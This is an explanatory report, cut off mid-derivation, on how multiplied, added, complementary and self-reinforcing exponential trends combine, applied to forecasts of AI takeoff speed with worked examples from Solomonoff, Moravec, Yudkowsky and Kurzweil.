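# How Exponential Growth Trends Combine, and What This Means for AI Takeoff Speed

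## Growth rates, doubling times and takeoff speed

Most of the drivers of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have grown roughly exponentially for a decade or longer. Computer chips do more calculation per dollar every year, and companies spend more on them. Researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less calculation, and the amount of research has also grown. While these trends last, AI progress will be fast. It is less clear whether the pace will hold steady or keep increasing. The answer affects takeoff speed, which is forecasters' term for how fast AI moves from one level of capability to a much higher one.

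### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic plots

A quantity's growth rate is its proportional change per unit of time. A company that goes from 100 to 150 employees in a year has the same growth rate as one that goes from 10,000 to 15,000, although the second added a hundred times as many people. Growth is exponential when this rate stays constant. The absolute increases then get bigger every year, which is why people often describe exponential growth as accelerating. Arguments about takeoff need a stricter definition. In this report, growth accelerates only if the growth rate itself rises, so even a steep exponential trend does not accelerate.

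A growth rate can also be expressed as a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If an input to AI grows fivefold a year, it doubles ln 5 / ln 2 ≈ 2.32 times a year, or once every 12 / 2.32 ≈ 5.2 months. Threefold growth a year means a doubling every 7.6 months, and tenfold growth means one every 3.6 months.

On a logarithmic plot, equal ratios take up equal height, so the climb from 1 to 10 is as tall as the climb from 10 to 100. An exponential trend is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and acceleration bends the line upward. Here, "twice as fast" means twice the slope, which halves the doubling time and turns fivefold growth a year into twenty-fivefold, not tenfold.

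### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is superexponential when its rate keeps rising, so that doubling times shrink. Two kinds are common in writing about AI, and they differ in how the doubling times shrink. The table shows three quantities that each first double after twelve months.

| Doublings completed | Exponential: months from the start | Double-exponential: months from the start | Hyperbolic: months from the start |
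|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 19 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 24 | 21 |
| 4 | 48 | 28 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 120 | 42 | just under 24 |
| 20 | 240 | 53 | just under 24 |

In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The growth rate of the quantity in the table doubles every year, so the quantity doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. Successive doublings take 12, 7, 5 and 3.9 months, and so on. The doubling times shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that the quantity remains finite at every date.

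In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If that fraction is half and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and infinitely many doublings fit inside 24 months. The equation therefore reaches infinity on a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. No physical quantity does this. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, that frictions in finite systems typically bring growth rates down well before the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. A hyperbolic forecast is therefore best read as a claim about growth over a limited period whose end it doesn't specify.

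After two doublings, the double-exponential and hyperbolic quantities in the table are only a month apart, which makes them hard to tell apart in noisy real data. The research group Epoch AI ran into this problem in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results not used in the fitting. On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than the alternatives. But several upward-bending curves did well on any given measure, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

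### The drivers of AI progress and effective compute

Chip performance (calculation per dollar) and spending on chips together determine how much physical computation AI developers have. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of AI performance. For example, the computation needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year, according to estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite. A laboratory whose algorithms become three times as efficient can do what would previously have required three times as many chips. Forecasters therefore multiply physical computation by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.

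Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate that chips improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 11, which the report rounds down to 10. Growth at that rate means doubling about every three and a half months, far faster than most technologies improve. The estimate treats all three rates as constant, so the combined growth is a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

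Research labour, the human and AI work that goes into research, acts through algorithmic efficiency, so it is not a fourth factor in that multiplication. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains how in a November 2026 commentary, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. According to Cotra (2026), researchers look for "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of a given amount of training computation, and they need computation for experiments to find them. If AI systems do part of this research, effective compute begins to influence its own growth rate, and the straight line may no longer be straight.

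More effective compute may not make AI proportionally more capable. Under strongly diminishing returns, exponential growth in effective compute might produce only a constant yearly improvement in what AI can do. If capabilities instead grow in proportion to effective compute, they grow exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome, or anything in between, is possible.

Measuring growth is further complicated because "capability" has no natural unit. One popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group called AI Futures Project, allows the time horizon to grow superexponentially even before AI speeds up research, on the reasoning that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks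 of every length and the time horizon will then have no finite value. The curve would go vertical because of how the time horizon is defined, even though the system's capability would still be finite.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that one parameter in that model, which governs whether time horizons grow superexponentially, could move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The model's builders later accepted much of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list disagreement about the shape of the time-horizon trend among the "huge weaknesses" of their original method. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

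### What takeoff speed measures

Takeoff speed is about how long it takes to get from one level to another, while timelines are about when some kind of AI arrives. Forecasters choose very different start and end levels for takeoff.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term "takeoff" familiar. Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

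Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) defines takeoff as starting much earlier. According to the summary published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the report measures the time from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can readily automate 100%. It weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run AI in place of every person doing those tasks. Most of this takeoff happens before Bostrom's begins, so the same sequence of events could be a ten-year takeoff by Davidson's definition and a one-month takeoff by Bostrom's.

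The AI Futures Project works with a ladder of milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can fully automate research on AI software.
- A top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work.
- Artificial superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

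Sources that use these milestones do not always measure takeoff over the same interval. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how to pace AI development, measures it from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI and cites the project's estimate of 1.5 years at full speed. The METR note uses "takeoff" only for the period after the Superhuman AI Researcher. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study of AI that improves its own software, measures from when companies first deploy AI that has automated AI research. It also assumes a constant supply of computation for experiments, so its takeoff excludes any boost from new chips.

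All of these definitions concern what AI can do. Davidson distinguishes them from impact takeoff, the speed at which AI changes the world, which he measures by how long world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Impact takeoff can be slower or faster than capability takeoff. Regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could hold back the impact of very capable AI for decades. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold until technology improves or the stock of machines and buildings grows. But if obstacles to adoption suddenly disappeared, the impact could arrive faster than the capabilities did. Economic statistics also lag, so dangerous capabilities may exist long before they show up in growth figures.

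The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test that needs no fixed start or end point. By this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson generalises the test by dividing each doubling time by the next. If world output took 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow.

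Agreed definitions would clear up some arguments about AI forecasts, but not all. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in their review for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### Fast growth and accelerating growth

A takeoff can be superexponential and still count as slow under Christiano's test. If every doubling of world output takes half as long as the one before, growth follows the hyperbolic pattern in the table above and accelerates throughout. But the ratio between successive doubling times is always 2, so the takeoff counts as slow, and the world would get years of warning. This is a problem for the distinction in *Takeoff*, a textbook section from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, which roughly treats slow takeoffs as exponential and fast ones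 as superexponential.

Steady growth can also be faster than accelerating growth. Suppose that two levels of capability are separated by ten doublings of effective compute, a factor of about a thousand. At a constant tenfold a year, the ten doublings take three years. If instead the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, they take thirteen years, even though this growth is hyperbolic and accelerates throughout. The length of a takeoff therefore depends on the initial growth rate and how much growth is needed, as well as on whether growth is accelerating.

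The AI Futures Project reports that a fast takeoff in its simulations usually requires each doubling of capabilities to take less time than the previous one. This isn't always necessary, because the speed of takeoff also depends on how far apart the milestones are and how fast AI is already improving when it reaches the first.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Cotra, capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, as measured on an internal index. The estimate is loose, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning,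 because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The pace appears to have increased. This could be a single step to a new constant rate or the start of a continuing acceleration. Lifland and colleagues modeled both. If the recent pace holds constant, they get a Superhuman AI Researcher by about the end of 2027. Their fuller model, in which automation speeds research up further, gives a median of February 2027, although part of that difference comes from a higher estimate of how good AI already is at research. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

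## Adding and multiplying separate exponential trends

AI progress can speed up with or without feedback. Steady exponential trends may combine into a total whose growth rate stays constant, rises or falls. The result depends on whether the trends multiply, add up or limit one another, and on when each begins and ends.

### Products and powers

When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If Q = A × B, then ln Q = ln A + ln B. A quantity's growth rate is the slope of its logarithm, so the slope for Q is the slope for A plus the slope for B. Doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, which means that the reciprocals of doubling times add too:

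1/T(Q) = 1/T(A) + 1/T(B)

For example, Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then effective compute, the product of the two, grows fifteenfold a year. At these rates, computation doubles every 5.2 months, efficiency every 7.6 months, and effective compute every 3.1 months. Epoch AI's range for growth in computation is fourfold to sixfold a year, which would put the doubling time of effective compute between 2.9 and 3.3 months.

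Yearly percentages do not add in this way. Fivefold growth is an increase of 400% and threefold growth is an increase of 200%, but fifteenfold growth is an increase of 1,400%, not 600%. Economists therefore measure growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, which do add. Fivefold growth is 1.61 log points and threefold growth is 1.10, which add up to 2.71, or fifteenfold growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this unit in its model of how AI speeds up AI research. One of the model's inputs is an efficiency gain of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold.

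The product grows at a constant rate as long as its factors do. Ten factors that each improve by 10% a year give a product that improves about 2.6-fold a year. On a logarithmic plot, each extra factor makes the line steeper but leaves it straight.

Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by the exponent, because ln(A^k) = k × ln A. *Stories for exponential growth* (Vipul Naik, 2014) gives an example in which a visible quantity x equals 0.82y², where y is hidden. If y grows exponentially, x grows at twice y's rate. The 0.82 affects the level of x but not its growth rate.

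An exponent below 1 represents diminishing returns. If some measure of performance rises with the square root of effective compute, fifteenfold growth in effective compute a year gives about 3.9-fold growth in performance. Performance still grows exponentially, but it doubles every 6.1 months instead of every 3.1. The constant yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues consider possible would occur if performance rose only with the logarithm of effective compute, since each doubling of effective compute would then add the same amount of performance.

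Capability has no natural unit, so the size of an exponent depends on how researchers choose to measure capability. Tadepalli faces this problem with the general level of AI technology. Data can identify only the ratios between the model's exponents, so Tadepalli uses ratios of observable growth rates.

### Sums

The sum of two exponentially growing quantities, A and B, grows at the average of their growth rates, g(A) and g(B), weighted by their sizes. In a given year, A gains g(A) × A and B gains g(B) × B, and dividing the combined gain by A + B gives this average. The faster-growing quantity makes up an increasing share of the total, so the total's growth rate rises towards the faster rate even though g(A) and g(B) stay constant.

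The table starts with 100 units that double every two years and 1 unit that doubles every six months.

| Years from the start | Slow part | Fast part | Total | Current doubling time of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 23.3 months |
| 2 | 200 | 16 | 216 | 19.6 months |
| 4 | 400 | 256 | 656 | 11.1 months |
| 6 | 800 | 4,096 | 4,896 | 6.8 months |
| 8 | 1,600 | 65,536 | 67,136 | 6.1 months |

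The fast part starts 6.64 doublings behind the slow one and gains 1.5 doublings a year, so it overtakes after about 4.4 years. The total doubles in 22 months, then 17, 12, 9 and 8. To someone who could see only the total, this would look much like hyperbolic growth. But the total can never grow faster than its fastest part, so its doubling time levels off at six months and the growth becomes exponential again.

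Demographers have an exact formula for the drift, which the course notes *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity* attribute to Keyfitz. When each part of a total grows at a constant rate, the total's growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of the parts' growth rates, weighted by size. With two parts, this variance is largest when they are equal in size and small when one is much larger. In the table's example, the total's growth rate therefore rises fastest when the faster-growing part overtakes the other.

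Ignoring the drift makes forecasts too low. A simplified projection in the notes starts in 1970 with 200 million people in the United States, growing at 0.75% a year, and 50 million in Mexico, growing at 3.5%. The combined population initially grows at 1.3% a year. Holding that rate constant for fifty years gives 479 million people. Projecting the two countries separately gives 579 million, and the combined growth rate reaches 2.1% by the end of the period. The opposite mistake is to attribute a change in the combined growth rate to a change in behaviour when only the mix of populations has changed. *Heterogeneity and the implied dynamics of regional growth rates* raises this possibility for an apparent turnaround in the growth of nonmetropolitan areas.

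### Complementary inputs and Amdahl's law

In a sum, growth in one part makes up for stagnation in another. Often it can't, because the inputs need each other. A kitchen with ten times as many cooks and the same single oven does not serve ten times as many dinners. Economists usually describe such cases with the constant-elasticity formula, in which A and B are the inputs, Y is the output and a is a weight between 0 and 1:

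Y = [a × A^ρ + (1 − a) × B^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes and the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a product of powers, A^a × B^(1−a). When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements. As ρ approaches negative infinity, output approaches the smaller input.

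The growth rate of output is again a weighted average of the input growth rates, with weights now proportional to a × A^ρ and (1 − a) × B^ρ. If ρ is negative, the faster-growing input loses weight, so the average moves towards the growth rate of the slower one. If the inputs grow at different constant rates, the growth rate of output changes at ρ times the weighted variance of those rates. It therefore rises for a sum, stays constant for a product and falls for a combination of complements.

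In a simple example, two inputs both start at 1, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. One doubles every six months and the other every two years. Output initially doubles every 9.6 months. Its doubling time is 18 months after two years and 23 months after four, close to the slow input's 24 months. Output can never be more than twice the slow input, however large the fast one gets.

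How soon the slow input determines output growth depends heavily on the elasticity. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a blog post about AI research, calculates how far output could rise if one input became unlimited and the other stayed fixed. If the inputs have equal weights and start out equal, output can at most double at an elasticity of 0.5, and can rise at most 4-fold at 0.67, 32-fold at 0.83 and about 1,000-fold at 0.91. For elasticities between 0.83 and 1, the formula gives similar results until the growing input has increased about 100,000-fold. The slowest input does eventually determine output growth, but that may happen long after the period a forecaster cares about.

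These ceilings also depend on the starting point. A commenter on the post imagined a world with a single, slow AI researcher called Bob. People there could apply the same formula to their own situation and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times faster, which is absurd. The formula assumes that the inputs are balanced today but can't show whether they are.

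Amdahl's law is a special case from computing. If a fraction P of a job can run on many processors at once and the rest must run step by step, N processors speed up the job by a factor of

1 / [(1 − P) + P/N]

For a job that is 95% parallel, going from one processor to two raises the speed by 90%, while going from 512 to 1,024 raises it by less than 2%. No matter how many processors are added, the job never runs 20 times as fast as it does on one. Its speed follows the constant-elasticity formula with an elasticity of 0.5, because the times for the two parts add up and speed is the reciprocal of time. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that effort on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. The limit applies to a job of fixed size. People with more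 processors often take on larger jobs, in which the sequential part is a smaller share of the work.

In *Hitting the Memory Wall*, Wulf and McKee (1994) applied similar reasoning to the exponential growth of processor speed, at 80% a year, and memory chip speed, at only 7%. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache, and they assumed that only 1% of requests had to go to main memory. Even so, they calculated that the average request would take 1.5 processor cycles in 2000, 8 in 2005 and 99 in 2010. About one instruction in five uses memory, so a faster processor would stop helping once the average request took more than 5 cycles.

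Wulf and McKee thought their prediction was probably wrong, because earlier forecasts that computers would stop getting faster had all relied on assumptions that turned out to be wrong. Ertl argues in *The Memory Wall Fallacy* that the weak assumption was the fixed 1%. Chip designers made caches fetch larger blocks of data at a time, and programmers rewrote software to use main memory less often. Some programs did become limited by memory, but others stopped being limited by it. A formula with fixed weights leaves out engineers' ability to reduce the need for a scarce input.

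The gap persists in AI chips. Between 2012 and 2022, arithmetic speed on Nvidia's graphics processors rose 80-fold, or about 55% a year, while the speed of moving data to and from memory rose 17-fold, or about 33% a year, according to Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Ma and Patterson say that memory limits language models while they generate text, because they produce it one piece at a time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds a sevenfold gain in arithmetic speed and a fourfold gain in memory speed from Nvidia's A100 chip to its more recent B200. Yet the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Other improvements evidently more than made up for any drag from memory over that year.

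Whole economies may work in a similar way. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a set of complementary tasks. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth in their model comes mostly from handing more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving just as fast. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that economic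 growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the slow tasks.

### Trends that start and stop at different dates

So far, every trend has run for the whole period. Real trends begin when someone finds a new way to improve a technology, and they fade when that method stops yielding gains. If efficiency alone grows threefold a year and computation then starts to grow fivefold a year, the doubling time of their product drops from 7.6 months to 3.1 and stays there. On a logarithmic plot, the product follows two straight lines that meet at a kink. If the roughly doubled pace at Anthropic is a kink of this kind, new sources of progress are contributing about as much as all the old ones together.

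Several kinks in a row can look like a smooth upward curve. For example, a technology's performance might be the product of factors that each double every two years once they start improving. If one factor improves in the first year and another starts improving each year after that, the doubling time for performance is 24 months in the first year, 12 in the second, 8 in the third and 6 in the fourth. This growth is superexponential, though no factor accelerates and none affects any other. It is milder than double-exponential growth because the growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same proportion. For double-exponential growth, the number of improving factors would have to grow exponentially.

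When a factor stops improving, the combined growth rate falls by the amount that factor contributed. Memory chip capacity is an example of a fading trend. Ma and Patterson report that the capacity of a single chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but that the latest quadrupling, which began in 2014, will take more than ten. The doubling time has therefore risen from 1.5 to 3 years to more than five. If a new trend starts just as an old one fades, the two changes can cancel out, leaving the combined trend a straight line on a log scale.

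When exponential trends are added, a fast trend that starts late has much the same effect as one that starts small. *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model* (Halley, 2026) simulates a virus that mutates into ever more infectious variants. Infections with the original strain double about every 17 days. The first faster variant appears on day 77 and the second on day 104, with doubling times of about 6 and 3.5 days. Each variant spreads roughly exponentially, but total infections grow faster than exponentially because newer, faster variants keep overtaking the older ones. With an endless supply of variants and people to infect, the number of infections would reach infinity after about 144 days. In a simulated population of seven billion, the virus starts to run out of people to infect around day 160, and the epidemic collapses.

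Halley's epidemic involves some feedback, because new variants arise in people who already have the virus, so more infections bring the next variant sooner. The acceleration in the example with a new factor every year doesn't come from feedback, since the starting dates are fixed in advance. The total alone can't distinguish the two cases, but plotting each component separately on a log scale helps. If the trends just start at different dates, each component is a straight line from its own starting date, whereas feedback makes at least one of them curve upward. This test is not conclusive, because a component such as algorithmic efficiency is made up of many smaller improvements that start and stop.

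### Many factors improved in turn

A technology can also improve exponentially when engineers work on only one factor at a time. Naik credits a version of this idea to Ben Kuhn, who suggested it in a comment about genetic sequencing. The cost of sequencing depends on several factors that multiply together, including how much DNA each round requires, how long a round takes and how many rounds are needed. If engineers improve each factor in turn by the same proportion, the total cost falls by that proportion each time.

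The decline is exponential only if the factors multiply. If a cost of 100 is the product of four factors and engineers halve a different factor each year, the cost falls exponentially, to 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. If the cost is instead the sum of four parts of 25 each, the same work on each part lowers it linearly, to 87.5, 75, 62.5 and 50.

The argument holds only if each improvement is about as hard to make as the last. It can still hold if engineers have to improve the factors in a particular order, as long as the best available step always gives about the same proportional gain. Naik thinks progress in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, fits this description well, because its algorithms contain other algorithms that programmers can improve separately.

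Naik doubts that the argument can explain very regular trends. If engineers can cut one factor by 5% this year and another by 5% next year, it is not clear why a larger budget wouldn't let them cut both this year. Budgets and difficulty vary, so the yearly gain should vary too. Naik concludes that multiplied factors explain why progress is roughly exponential, but not why some trends stay so close to exponential for so long.

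Naik suggests that coordination between companies smooths the trend instead. Chip manufacturers must plan their factories before they know what researchers will achieve, so they rely on a shared industry roadmap. A research company that falls short of the roadmap loses customers, while one that gets ahead of it spends extra money on technology that no factory is ready to use. Naik calls this explanation highly speculative. It also can't explain the exponential growth itself, since an industry that could choose its pace would presumably have chosen a faster one.

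Averaging might also make the combined trend steadier, because when many factors are improving, a good year for one can offset a bad year for another. With 25 equally important factors whose yearly gains vary independently, the combined growth rate varies only a fifth as much, relative to its average, as the growth rate of a single factor. But this doesn't work if the same boom or shortage affects all the factors.

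Another commenter objected that algorithms can't keep improving forever, because every problem has a most efficient possible algorithm. Naik agreed, and defended the argument only for the period when obvious inefficiencies remain.

### What "independent" means

Forecasters often call the trends behind AI progress "independent", which can mean several things. Trends are separately measured if they come from different data and do not count the same improvement twice. They are causally separate if changing one would not change the other. They are statistically uncorrelated if an unusually high value of one does not help you predict the other.

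The product rule requires only that the factors multiply to give the total and do not overlap. Overlap is easy to miss. For example, the fivefold growth in training computation already includes the benefit of better chips, so multiplying it by the improvement in chip performance would count that benefit twice. But the factors can affect each other. Even if growing computation were the sole cause of every gain in efficiency, the two growth rates would still add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

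Once conditions change, a forecaster needs to know whether one trend depends on the other. Suppose efficiency has been growing threefold a year and companies stop adding computation. If the trends are causally separate, efficiency keeps growing at the same rate and effective compute doubles every 7.6 months. If half of efficiency's growth rate depended on having more computation for experiments each year, effective compute would double only every 15 months. The link can also run the other way. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips.

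A forecast of combined growth is more uncertain when the errors in the separate growth rates are positively correlated. For example, the estimates of two growth rates might each have a standard deviation of half a doubling a year. If the errors are uncorrelated, they partly cancel, and the combined rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings a year. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is a full doubling a year. After five years, a one-standard-deviation error would make the forecast wrong by a factor of about 12 in the first case and 32 in the second.

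Results can be correlated even when the estimates behind them come from unrelated sources. Tadepalli draws each input to the model at random and independently of the others, because the estimates come from separate data. The model then divides two kinds of AI progress, in efficiency and in the range of tasks that AI can do, by the same estimate of growth in research effort, so a low estimate makes research look more productive in both.

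We may learn little about any of these links from past data. Two quantities that both grow exponentially are almost perfectly correlated over time, even if they are unrelated, because both keep rising. A better check is whether their growth rates rise and fall together. But if both rates have been constant, there is no variation to compare, and the data look the same whether the trends are causally separate or one has been driving the other.

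## When one trend speeds up another

Feedback changes trends' growth rates, whereas adding or multiplying trends leaves each one's growth rate unchanged. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Ray Solomonoff, 1985) works through an early example in which computers do the research that makes computers better.

### Researchers who run on the computers they improve

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) retells Solomonoff's argument with simple numbers. In the example, computer speeds double every two years. AI researchers then take over the work of making computers faster, running on the computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, by which point computer speed would have passed every finite level.

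Each doubling still takes two years of thinking, but the researchers do that thinking in less and less calendar time. The total is four years if they move to new machines only when a doubling is complete. If they upgraded continuously, their speed would reach infinity sooner, after 2 / ln 2 ≈ 2.9 years.

Solomonoff's own model depends on the number of researchers, not their speed. It tracks the size of the computer science community, c, which includes both people and machines and starts at 1, and the computing power that a dollar buys, x, which also starts at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

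dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × c

The first equation means that money buys more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff chose k so that the original community would double x every four years. If c stayed constant, x would grow exponentially, and if x stayed constant, c would grow linearly. When both can change, they reach infinity on a finite date at any positive level of spending.

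The date is not very sensitive to spending. If a year's budget at the starting price buys as much computing capacity as the whole human community has, infinity arrives after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Solomonoff expected the hardware for ten thousand human-level machines to cost $100 million by about 2025, and thought that spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later.

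Solomonoff thought infinity "a bit high" and instead predicted at least hundredfold growth over those 11 years. The critical assumption, in Solomonoff's view, was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and nobody could be sure that another such technology would always turn up.

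According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that the feedback can produce a singularity even if the speed-up is only quadratic, not exponential. Suppose that each generation of computers takes the same amount of thinking to design, that the first takes 24 months, and that the nth generation runs n² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never exceeds about 3.3 years, however many generations there are. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on. Ten generations take 6 years, a thousand take 15 and a million take 29. Progress is still very fast, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

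*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) also models the transition from human to machine research. Each equal addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor. People add to knowledge at a steady pace, while computers add to it in proportion to their power. At first, computing power grows almost exponentially because computers contribute little. If it initially doubles every two years, computers do 1% of the research about 13 years before the singularity, 9% about 7 years before, and half only 2 years before. Even when they do 9%, the growth rate is only a tenth higher than at the start.

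Moravec then called the multiplying assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But much weaker assumptions also produce a singularity. Suppose the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge. Total computing power then grows as the square of knowledge, and research done by computers still reaches infinity in a finite time. If total computing power is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential.

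### Engineers who already use computers

Engineers have long used computers to design computers, and progress has not become infinitely fast. Tim Tyler, a commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog, argued that this use of computers already made Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, recursive. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that using a product in one's work isn't enough to create strong feedback. Similarly, buying a bond raises an investor's income, but that income compounds only if the investor keeps reinvesting the interest.

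Yudkowsky tests for feedback by imagining a sudden change in the quantity and asking how much its growth rate would respond. If Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, he would expect the next doubling to take perhaps 19 months instead of 18, or perhaps 17 if they received sealed computers from 2018. The difference is small because computing power was not what limited their work. If the engineers were instead software running on Intel's chips, moving to chips six doublings ahead would make them think 64 times as fast, and the growth rate would rise 64-fold.

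In Yudkowsky's equation for this second case, y is the research time that the engineers experience, and computing speed is e^y:

dy/dt = e^y

With an original doubling time of 18 months, the solution reaches infinity after about 26 months. Yudkowsky did not expect this either. He also considered a version in which research stalls. If engineers 64 times as fast as people got stuck for ten years of their own time, the delay would last only eight weeks for everyone else. This assumes their factories, sensors and robots have sped up just as much, since otherwise the slow equipment would determine the pace.

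The guess about Intel is the weak point. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how the company's engineers worked, and no one in the discussion had measurements. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together, which would still cost little compared with its other expenses, but he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

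Tyler's objection also raises a problem with the equation. The 18-month doubling time describes engineers whose tools kept improving. If those tools caused part of the progress, the same engineers would have been slower with fixed tools, and using 18 months in the equation counts the benefit of better tools twice. We can't measure this error from past data, because engineers' tools improved throughout. But Moravec's results show how large it would have to be to prevent a singularity. Engineers running on their own chips would still reach a singularity if computing speed would have grown with the square of research time with fixed tools, but they would produce only exponential growth if it would have grown linearly.

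The economist Robin Hanson objected more generally in the comments that several factors can each encourage the next in a loop without making growth accelerate. He also said that Yudkowsky's equation leaves out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's model of computing contains the kind of loop that Hanson had in mind. Kurzweil set it out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book *The Singularity Is Near*. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a dollar buys. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

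V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V = c₁c₂W

Better computers produce knowledge, which produces better computers, but this feedback is only strong enough to make W grow exponentially, at the constant rate c₁c₂.

Kurzweil gets a double exponential by adding a trend from outside the loop. Spending on computing, N, grows exponentially as c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to total computing power, which is spending multiplied by computing power per dollar:

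dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

Dividing both sides by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is

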